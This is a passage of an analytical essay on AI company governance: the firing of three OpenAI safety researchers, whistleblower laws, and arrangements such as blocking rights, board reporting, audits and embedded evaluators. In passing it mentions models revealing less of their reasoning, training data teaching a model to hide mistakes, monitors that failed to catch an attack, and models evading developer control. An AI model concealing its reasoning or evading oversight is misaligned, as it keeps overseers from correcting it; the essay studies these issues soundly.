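Within weeks of The Information's September report that Astra revealed less of its thinking, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of the dismissals on 1 October.

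OpenAI apparently gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
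- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property.
- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and says she asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

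OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October, its research leaders said that the three had violated clear policies and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The leaders also said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their statement, which Financial Express reproduces, doesn't describe the further breach.

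All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company or being The Information's source. They say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to limit unreadable designs. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed the company's secrets first. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the attack, so Korbak had a reason to talk to him too. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

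Some of the dispute is about rules. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company hadn't approved Signal but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the email account was not in itself a problem. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and he and his colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. The deleted messages might have shown a leak or cleared the people accused of one.

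The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for their views. Balesni wrote that they lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Both explanations could be true, because a company can find a real breach by someone whose objections annoy it and punish her more severely than it would anyone else. To tell whether that happened, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated others who did the same.

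Twenty House Democrats asked for much of this information in a letter to Altman dated 29 October. They wanted to know what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked for answers by 13 November, and no reply seems to be public.

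### What colleagues may conclude

Korbak and colleagues sent their own letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he has an interest in the conclusion, but frightened employees would be unlikely to tell a newspaper themselves.

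The dismissals could make people more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. In the earlier example, a researcher who expected to lose 2 from reprisals spoke up if she saw more than a 30 per cent chance of success. If the dismissals lead her to expect a loss of 6, she needs more than a 70 per cent chance to speak up. A precise account of what her colleagues did wrong would let her avoid it, and her expected loss might fall again.

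A general assurance helps her less, because OpenAI would presumably deny retaliating either way. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the company's strong agreement with the letter's recommendations, though he accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself. He also recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security concerns to the board. Employees who believe Aschenbrenner will probably see the new dismissals the same way, whatever the real reasons were in either case.

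### Management's case for secrecy

OpenAI's research leaders said they couldn't do their work "without a high degree of trust". An executive who expects her emails to reach a rival or a reporter will tell the safety team less, and the team needs to know about models long before the public does. Descriptions of an unfixed security hole could help attackers. A leaked training method could spread to less careful companies, which may be worse for safety than secrecy. The dismissed researchers' complaint about The Information's article partly supports the argument that leaks can harm safety, since they thought a leak had made it harder for companies to agree on limits.

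Anthropic set a similar limit when it agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's. It told its own staff to share information with them, but excluded some categories, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks.

Unfortunately, Balesni was worried about architecture. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on its design, so a rule that keeps designs secret also hides some of the decisions that outsiders would most want to question. Staff can sometimes avoid this problem by describing the consequence without the method, for instance how much of its reasoning a new model leaves unwritten. Balesni says he did roughly this when he removed the secrets from his proposal. Employees can do this safely only if the company says beforehand which details count as secret and who may approve a conversation. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for such rules.

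### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would add federal protection.

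| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Employees and independent contractors |
| **What must be at stake** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own rules | A breach of EU law, such as the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or security weak enough to allow theft of the technology |
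| **Whom they can tell** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The company, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | A superior, federal regulators, the US attorney general or Congress |
| **What stays unprotected** | Disclosures to the press, the public or outside researchers | Dangers that break no EU law, and most disclosures made straight to the public | Disclosures to the press, the public or outside researchers |

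SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Employees who report a danger are protected if they had reasonable cause to believe in it, even if they turn out to be wrong. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These updates would at least address the silence that discouraged the students in King's study.

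The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring chose recipients allowed under California's SB 53. Whether the law protected them depends on their jobs and on how bad they could reasonably expect an attack to be. It would not protect whoever showed the emails to the New York Times from retaliation for doing so, and it does not cover conversations with METR or Redwood. Coxon would not have been covered either, both because he built models and because he made his concerns public. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior, but a company may break no law by releasing a model against its safety team's advice.

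The EU whistleblower directive allows more. An employee can go public if the authorities haven't acted in time, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The second condition might fit a dangerous model well. But the directive takes effect through member states' laws, so a researcher employed in San Francisco probably couldn't use it to contest a dismissal there.

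SB 53 could also force a company to justify a dismissal. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose Korbak sued over his internal objections to less readable models. He would first have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe they posed a specific and substantial danger, which is hard for a tendency that has not yet hurt anyone. If he succeeded, OpenAI would need to produce evidence of the breach it has kept private. None of the three researchers is known to have sued.

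The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise could cover the outside researchers SB 53 leaves out, but OpenAI could later withdraw it, like any other informal grant of authority.

### Influence outside and trust inside

When safety staff go outside, overseers can learn what management didn't tell them. Constantin reports that OpenAI's 31 August reply to Representative Greg Casar did not mention the employees' warnings about monitoring. Casar and his colleagues cited those warnings in a letter in October, after the New York Times had published them. The same day, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This result strengthens the employees' case for better monitoring, but OpenAI announced it three months after the attack.

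Authorities also have powers that employees lack. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, which he blamed on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. He wants a court to order the company to test and develop its models safely, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The suit is not about the dismissals, and nobody has reported that a whistleblower prompted it. An attorney general who had heard about the monitoring in the spring could at least have asked OpenAI about it before July.

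Coxon's post reached a much larger audience, with more than 100 million views. Fortune (2026) notes that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, so the public was probably responding to the summer's attacks as much as to him. The attention gave him influence over public opinion of AI companies but no say in what Anthropic releases. By November he doubted that leaving had been right, and he told his Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research and that he might go back.

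OpenAI's investigators looked through personal phones, and the people OpenAI dismissed had been close to its most sensitive safety work. Whoever was at fault, executives and safety staff will probably both be more careful about what they tell each other. The outside assessors who gained access to OpenAI in November are not a confidential alternative either. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee approaches one of them, Apollo Research, without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

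The possibility that staff will take their concerns outside may do more good than their actually doing so. In the earlier model of promises, management gained 10 by overruling the team. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that someone reports the refusal to a regulator, and that the company would lose 50 if they did. The expected loss of 10 cancels the gain, so management can expect no benefit from overruling the team, even if nobody ever reports it.

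An executive can also reduce the expected loss from a disclosure by keeping warnings out of writing or giving the safety team less access to new models. She has more reason to do so if she expects the disclosure to reach rivals and reporters than if it would go to an official who must keep trade secrets confidential. Protected reports to a regulator therefore probably damage trust less than leaks do, although no executive is known to have heeded a safety warning for fear of such a report.

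## Which arrangements keep safety advice alive?

Safety staff have less reason to take their warnings outside a company if those warnings can influence decisions inside it. A company can change what happens when executives don't trust a safety team, even though it can't order them to trust it. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from spaceflight, banking and defence. Much of it consists of case histories, because nobody has randomly assigned these arrangements to organisations.

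### A right to stop the launch

If a safety team has blocking authority, its serious warnings take effect unless someone higher up overrides them, so an executive can no longer refuse a warning by not reading the report. The team also has more reason to look for faults, since in the model of effort described earlier, investigators search harder when their findings affect the decision.

The right does little good if the person who holds it also wants the launch, as Mulloy did when he waived his own constraint before Challenger. The Columbia inquiry therefore recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to own the engineering requirements and decide on every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set one up, and the chief engineer gave named specialists, called warrant holders, the power to approve or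 refuse departures from the requirements in their field. A few years after the Columbia accident, NASA replaced this system with one that ran through the engineering departments of its centres.

NASA found it hard to keep safety oversight independent. *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the organisation building a new heavy rocket and crew capsule. Officials there with authority over engineering and safety also had management duties, so they were overseeing work they helped to run. This exposed them to the cost and schedule pressure that the Columbia inquiry had wanted to keep away from people in their role.

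Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues had simulated the first version of the authority in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005). In some runs, the authority's early success earned it respect, which made further success easier. In others, it started well but then lost credibility and the influence it needed to recover. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, but this one suggests that a formal right can weaken much as informal trust does.

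### How a blocking right can delay the conversation

Suppose a company is building a model between January and June, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the training data contain a serious fault, such as examples that teach the model to hide its mistakes. Replacing the data takes one week in January and ten weeks in May. If the product manager consults the safety team in January, the team is sure to find any fault. If she waits until May, the team has less time and only a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

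If the team can only advise, the manager loses an average of 0.2 × 1, or 0.2 weeks, by consulting it in January. That is short enough that she will probably consult the team and take its advice.

If the team can stop work at any stage, the manager has a reason to consult it later. The January version has dozens of minor faults that the engineers would have fixed anyway, and the team holds up the project for two weeks while they fix them. Consulting the team in January therefore delays the project by 2.2 weeks on average. By May the minor faults are gone, and the expected delay is one week (a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault, times a 50 per cent chance that the team finds it, times ten weeks to fix it). The manager waits until May, and the chance of launching with the serious fault rises from zero to 10 per cent. If the team does find the fault in May, it has to ask for ten weeks when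 customers already have a launch date, and the manager's superiors will be tempted to override it.

The company can avoid this by letting the team block only the launch and treating anything it says earlier as advice. The manager then loses 0.2 weeks again if she consults the team in January, and still loses one week if she waits until May, so the team's right to block now gives her a reason to come early. The example assumes that she would accept a fix that takes little time. If she would refuse even that, the team is better off with the broader right, despite the delays.

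### A line to the board

If a safety team can report to the board, directors can reconsider warnings that management has rejected. Rejections also become harder to hide, so an executive who expects directors to read about them has a reason to make only those she can defend.

A manager may see it as an attack when a researcher decides for herself to take a warning to a board member. She doesn't have to go over her manager's head if the company sends the board every rejected warning above a certain severity. Anthropic comes close to this by sending its board the internal criticism along with the decision, but only for its periodic reports. Sending the board every disagreement would bury the important ones, and board members who understand less about AI than the executives do may ask the executives what to think.

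The best statistical evidence is about the standing of risk officers at banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the banking experience of the directors on the board's risk committee and how often the committee met.

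Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares did better. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

This doesn't show that the risk officers caused the difference. A cautious bank may pay its risk officer well, but it would have avoided bad loans even with a weaker one. Using the previous year's score and adjusting for other differences between banks reduces this problem but can't remove it. The study could also underestimate the officers' effect if banks that plan to take more risk hire stronger officers to manage it. The index also doesn't measure refusals, so a highly paid officer would have raised a bank's score even if the chief executive always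 ignored them.

### Reasons in writing, with a date for review

Management could be required to write down why it overruled each warning, what result would show that it was wrong, and when somebody would check. In the coding-agent example, the executive might have written: "We are launching because another server keeps copies of the logs. We are wrong if any log is missing from it. The team will check in two weeks." The team would have known what to test and wouldn't have had to guess whether she had read the report. In King's study, getting no reply was what made students doubt the point of speaking up.

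The review date matters because, without one, an uneventful launch starts to look like proof that the warning was wrong. Naming the test in advance commits the executive to evidence that could show she was mistaken.

NASA overruled two of its most senior advisers in roughly this way in June 2006. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recorded themselves as "no-go" for the next flight of the Shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. He said publicly that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the Shuttle, and that more delay would crowd the remaining flights before the fleet retired in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew had a refuge, and did not appeal.

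Discovery flew safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right. Other engineers could see what Griffin believed, and they could see that the two men had objected without losing their standing. Scolese, one of the two, became NASA's associate administrator the following year. A junior engineer might still have doubted that she would fare as well if she objected.

Documenting decisions can also become routine. Mulloy's waivers were formal decisions too, and he justified them by past experience that included the damage itself. Someone other than the executive should therefore do the review before the next launch.

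Company lawyers may also object. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that evidence that a company knew of a possible harm and didn't respond properly may help to prove negligence in court. An executive could respond by writing reasons too vague to test. A company could discourage this by having the safety team say whether each reason is clear enough to check.

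### Staff and money that management can't take back

Executives can stop unwelcome advice by reassigning the people who give it, without having to reject any of it. A company can make this harder by fixing the team's headcount and computing power for several years, and by requiring the board's consent to dismiss the team's head or merge it with another team. The people who remember earlier advice being refused would then be more likely to stay together.

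Most of the evidence shows what happens when safety teams aren't protected. NASA let its safety staff shrink before Challenger, and Credit Suisse replaced experienced risk analysts with juniors before Archegos collapsed. The Columbia inquiry recommended that NASA's headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct authority over the Shuttle's safety staff. Companies and agencies also cut such teams for other reasons, so these cases can't show how much difference protection would have made.

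Promises about resources are often too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that required the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". That phrase doesn't settle how much is sufficient if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

Protection also has drawbacks. A team whose money and jobs are secure has less need to be useful to the people who build the models, and may spend years on problems that interest nobody else. It might also keep people whose work is poor. Multi-year funding that ends with an outside review of the team's work would reduce some of these problems, provided the executives the team had opposed didn't choose the reviewers.

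### Comparing warnings with what happened

With a record of past warnings and their outcomes, an executive who remembers only the false alarms could see the faults the team caught, and the team could see which of its tests had not predicted any real faults.

Feedback of this kind works well in weather forecasting. Murphy and Winkler found in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Unlike safety teams, forecasters learn within a day whether they were right and make hundreds of forecasts a year.

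A scorecard based on so few warnings can mislead. In an earlier example, 19 per cent of a good team's warnings were right, but only about 11 per cent were once it began to exaggerate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change, with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly concluding that a good team is exaggerating, an executive would need to see roughly 110 warnings. At the good team's rate, that would take more than 450 launches, and she will probably have made up her mind about the team long before then.

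The team can get results faster by including smaller predictions in each warning. When it warns that attackers might misuse a model, for example, it can also predict that the current monitor will miss more than a tenth of a set of test attacks. Somebody can run that test within days, whether or not management heeds the warning. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed the Hugging Face attack against its new monitors. But the easiest predictions to check may not be the important ones, and a team that wants a good score could avoid warning about anything rare. The record is therefore better used as a shared reference than as a basis for pay.

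### Close enough to know, far enough to object

Most of these arrangements put some distance between the safety team and the people who run the product. This distance helps the team say what it thinks, but can also keep the team from learning what is going on.

*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the US Defense Science Board, lists several reasons why military red teams can fail. A team can lose its independence when the bureaucracy captures it. It can also be too far from the decisions, or deal so little with the people whose plans it attacks that they regard it as one more critic on the sidelines. Some teams don't take the job seriously. The Board also warned that a team that leaks its findings loses the confidence of decision-makers. The Board relied on its members' experience and reviews of particular programmes, not a count of successes and failures,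 so it couldn't determine which fault is most common.

David Woods, an engineer who studies how organisations handle risk, addressed the same problem in *Creating Foresight* (2003), his testimony to a US Senate committee after Columbia. He argued that a safety office has to meet four requirements:

- An **independent** office can challenge what senior managers assume.
- An **involved** office takes part in everyday decisions, for example on waivers and on what counts as an anomaly.
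- An **informed** office finds out for itself how the organisation actually works.
- An **informative** office tells managers about weaknesses in a form they can act on.

Woods argued that a safety office needs both independence and involvement, but more of one tends to mean less of the other. In an invented example, a team inside the product group hears about 90 per cent of serious faults, but its members report only half of them plainly because they have to work with the people responsible. Management acts on 60 per cent of those reports, so it deals with 27 per cent of the faults (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6). A distant office hears about only 30 per cent of the faults. It reports 95 per cent of those plainly, but management acts on half the reports because it thinks the office doesn't understand the product. Management therefore deals with 14 per cent of the faults.

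A third team works beside the engineers, but somebody outside the product group decides its members' pay and promotion. If it hears about 80 per cent of the faults and reports 80 per cent of those, and management acts on 55 per cent of the reports, then management acts on about 35 per cent of all faults. The team hears about fewer faults than the inside team and reports a smaller share of them than the distant office, but none of its three rates is very low. NASA later tried something like this with engineers who worked on projects but had a separate line to the chief engineer. The Accountability Office's report shows how easily the separation can disappear when one person holds both jobs.

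### What AI companies have promised in writing

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk governance was 20 per cent, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent.

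Five of the criteria bear directly on whether advice survives. The second and third come closest to measuring internal transparency.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speak-up culture** | 90% | 25% | G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, most others 10% or less |
| **Reporting risks to management and the board** | 75% | 75% | G42 and Amazon 50%, xAI and Cohere 0% |
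| **Sharing test results** | 77% | 64% | Microsoft 64%, Google DeepMind 43% |
| **Ability to challenge management** | 25% | 50% | G42 and NVIDIA 50%, seven companies 10% or less |
| **Risk committee on the board** | 25% | 90% | Naver 90%, nine companies 10% or less |

OpenAI scored 90 per cent on a separate criterion for having an advisory committee, but only 50 per cent for challenging management, because its leaders can decide without the committee. Anthropic scored highest on speaking up because it promised an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

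These scores measure what the documents say. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't include a promise not to retaliate, although the company's separate policy on raising concerns does. Companies also revise the documents. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named the three councils that might review a decision, but the newer one mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

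A company could get a perfect score for speaking up and still have no channel for warnings that managers hear and overrule. Anthropic's channel is for reporting breaches of its policy. If the two officers hear a warning, judge the risk acceptable and launch, they have followed the policy, so the person who gave the warning has no breach to report.

### Would staff tell an auditor?

An outside auditor can interrupt the decline by asking people what they stopped reporting. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. Homewood and colleagues also expect some employees to censor themselves, because they may fear retaliation, think that nothing will change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Another reason they give is that employees may share in the gains from staying quiet, since a launch or a higher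 share price rewards the whole company. One study found that groups behaved less honestly when they shared a reward.

Homewood and colleagues propose anonymous surveys and private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and a clear statement from management of what staff may tell a reviewer. They also suggest paying bonuses for compliance, which could have the same measurement problems as safety bonuses. Anonymity can be hard to provide, because if only three people ran the test that an interviewee describes, her manager can guess who she is. Reviewers could avoid this by interviewing the whole team, so that taking part doesn't identify anyone.

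In a compliance review, auditors check only whether a company followed its own rules. They could find that OpenAI had fully followed its framework in a year when management rejected every recommendation from its advisory group.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as testing its models. Auditors would have access to governance records and staff interviews. The records matter because an auditor who can read the warnings and the replies relies less on staff being willing to speak up. At the highest of the proposal's four levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

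An auditing firm that wants to keep a large client may be lenient, particularly if it also sells the client other services. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before they move between auditing and the industry.

### Embedded evaluators since September

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which an outsider with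 access only to the model can't examine.

Anthropic acted first, but its first choice of partner raised doubts about independence. Six days after Amodei's promise, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such ties.

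METR's position is stronger. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except for some categories, such as model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

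An earlier METR project shows that an outsider with access can publicly disagree with parts of a company's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's own staff might have found it harder to publish such a disagreement.

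The same project shows the limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also said the project was separate from the September pledge. The project therefore can't count as a result of embedding.

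OpenAI has done only part of what Altman promised. In November it named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

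Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (carried by Boise State Public Radio) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, although the programme may satisfy OpenAI's looser commitment under the White House accord that AI companies signed later in September.

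The terms on staff interviews matter most for overruled advice. Suppose a tester on OpenAI's approved list tells Apollo that management ignored her warning. Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. That is better than silence, but the public may never learn what the tester took a risk to say. Testers may also hesitate to speak after the October dismissals. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared a search of their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

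At OpenAI, Apollo, METR and Transluce will examine models, monitors and tests, and Goodfire will mainly help researchers debug training. None of these four assignments, as announced, covers how executives treat the company's safety staff. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers findings about the company's practices as well as its models, so METR could in principle report that executives kept rejecting a warning. But METR's two November reports were about the speed of AI research.
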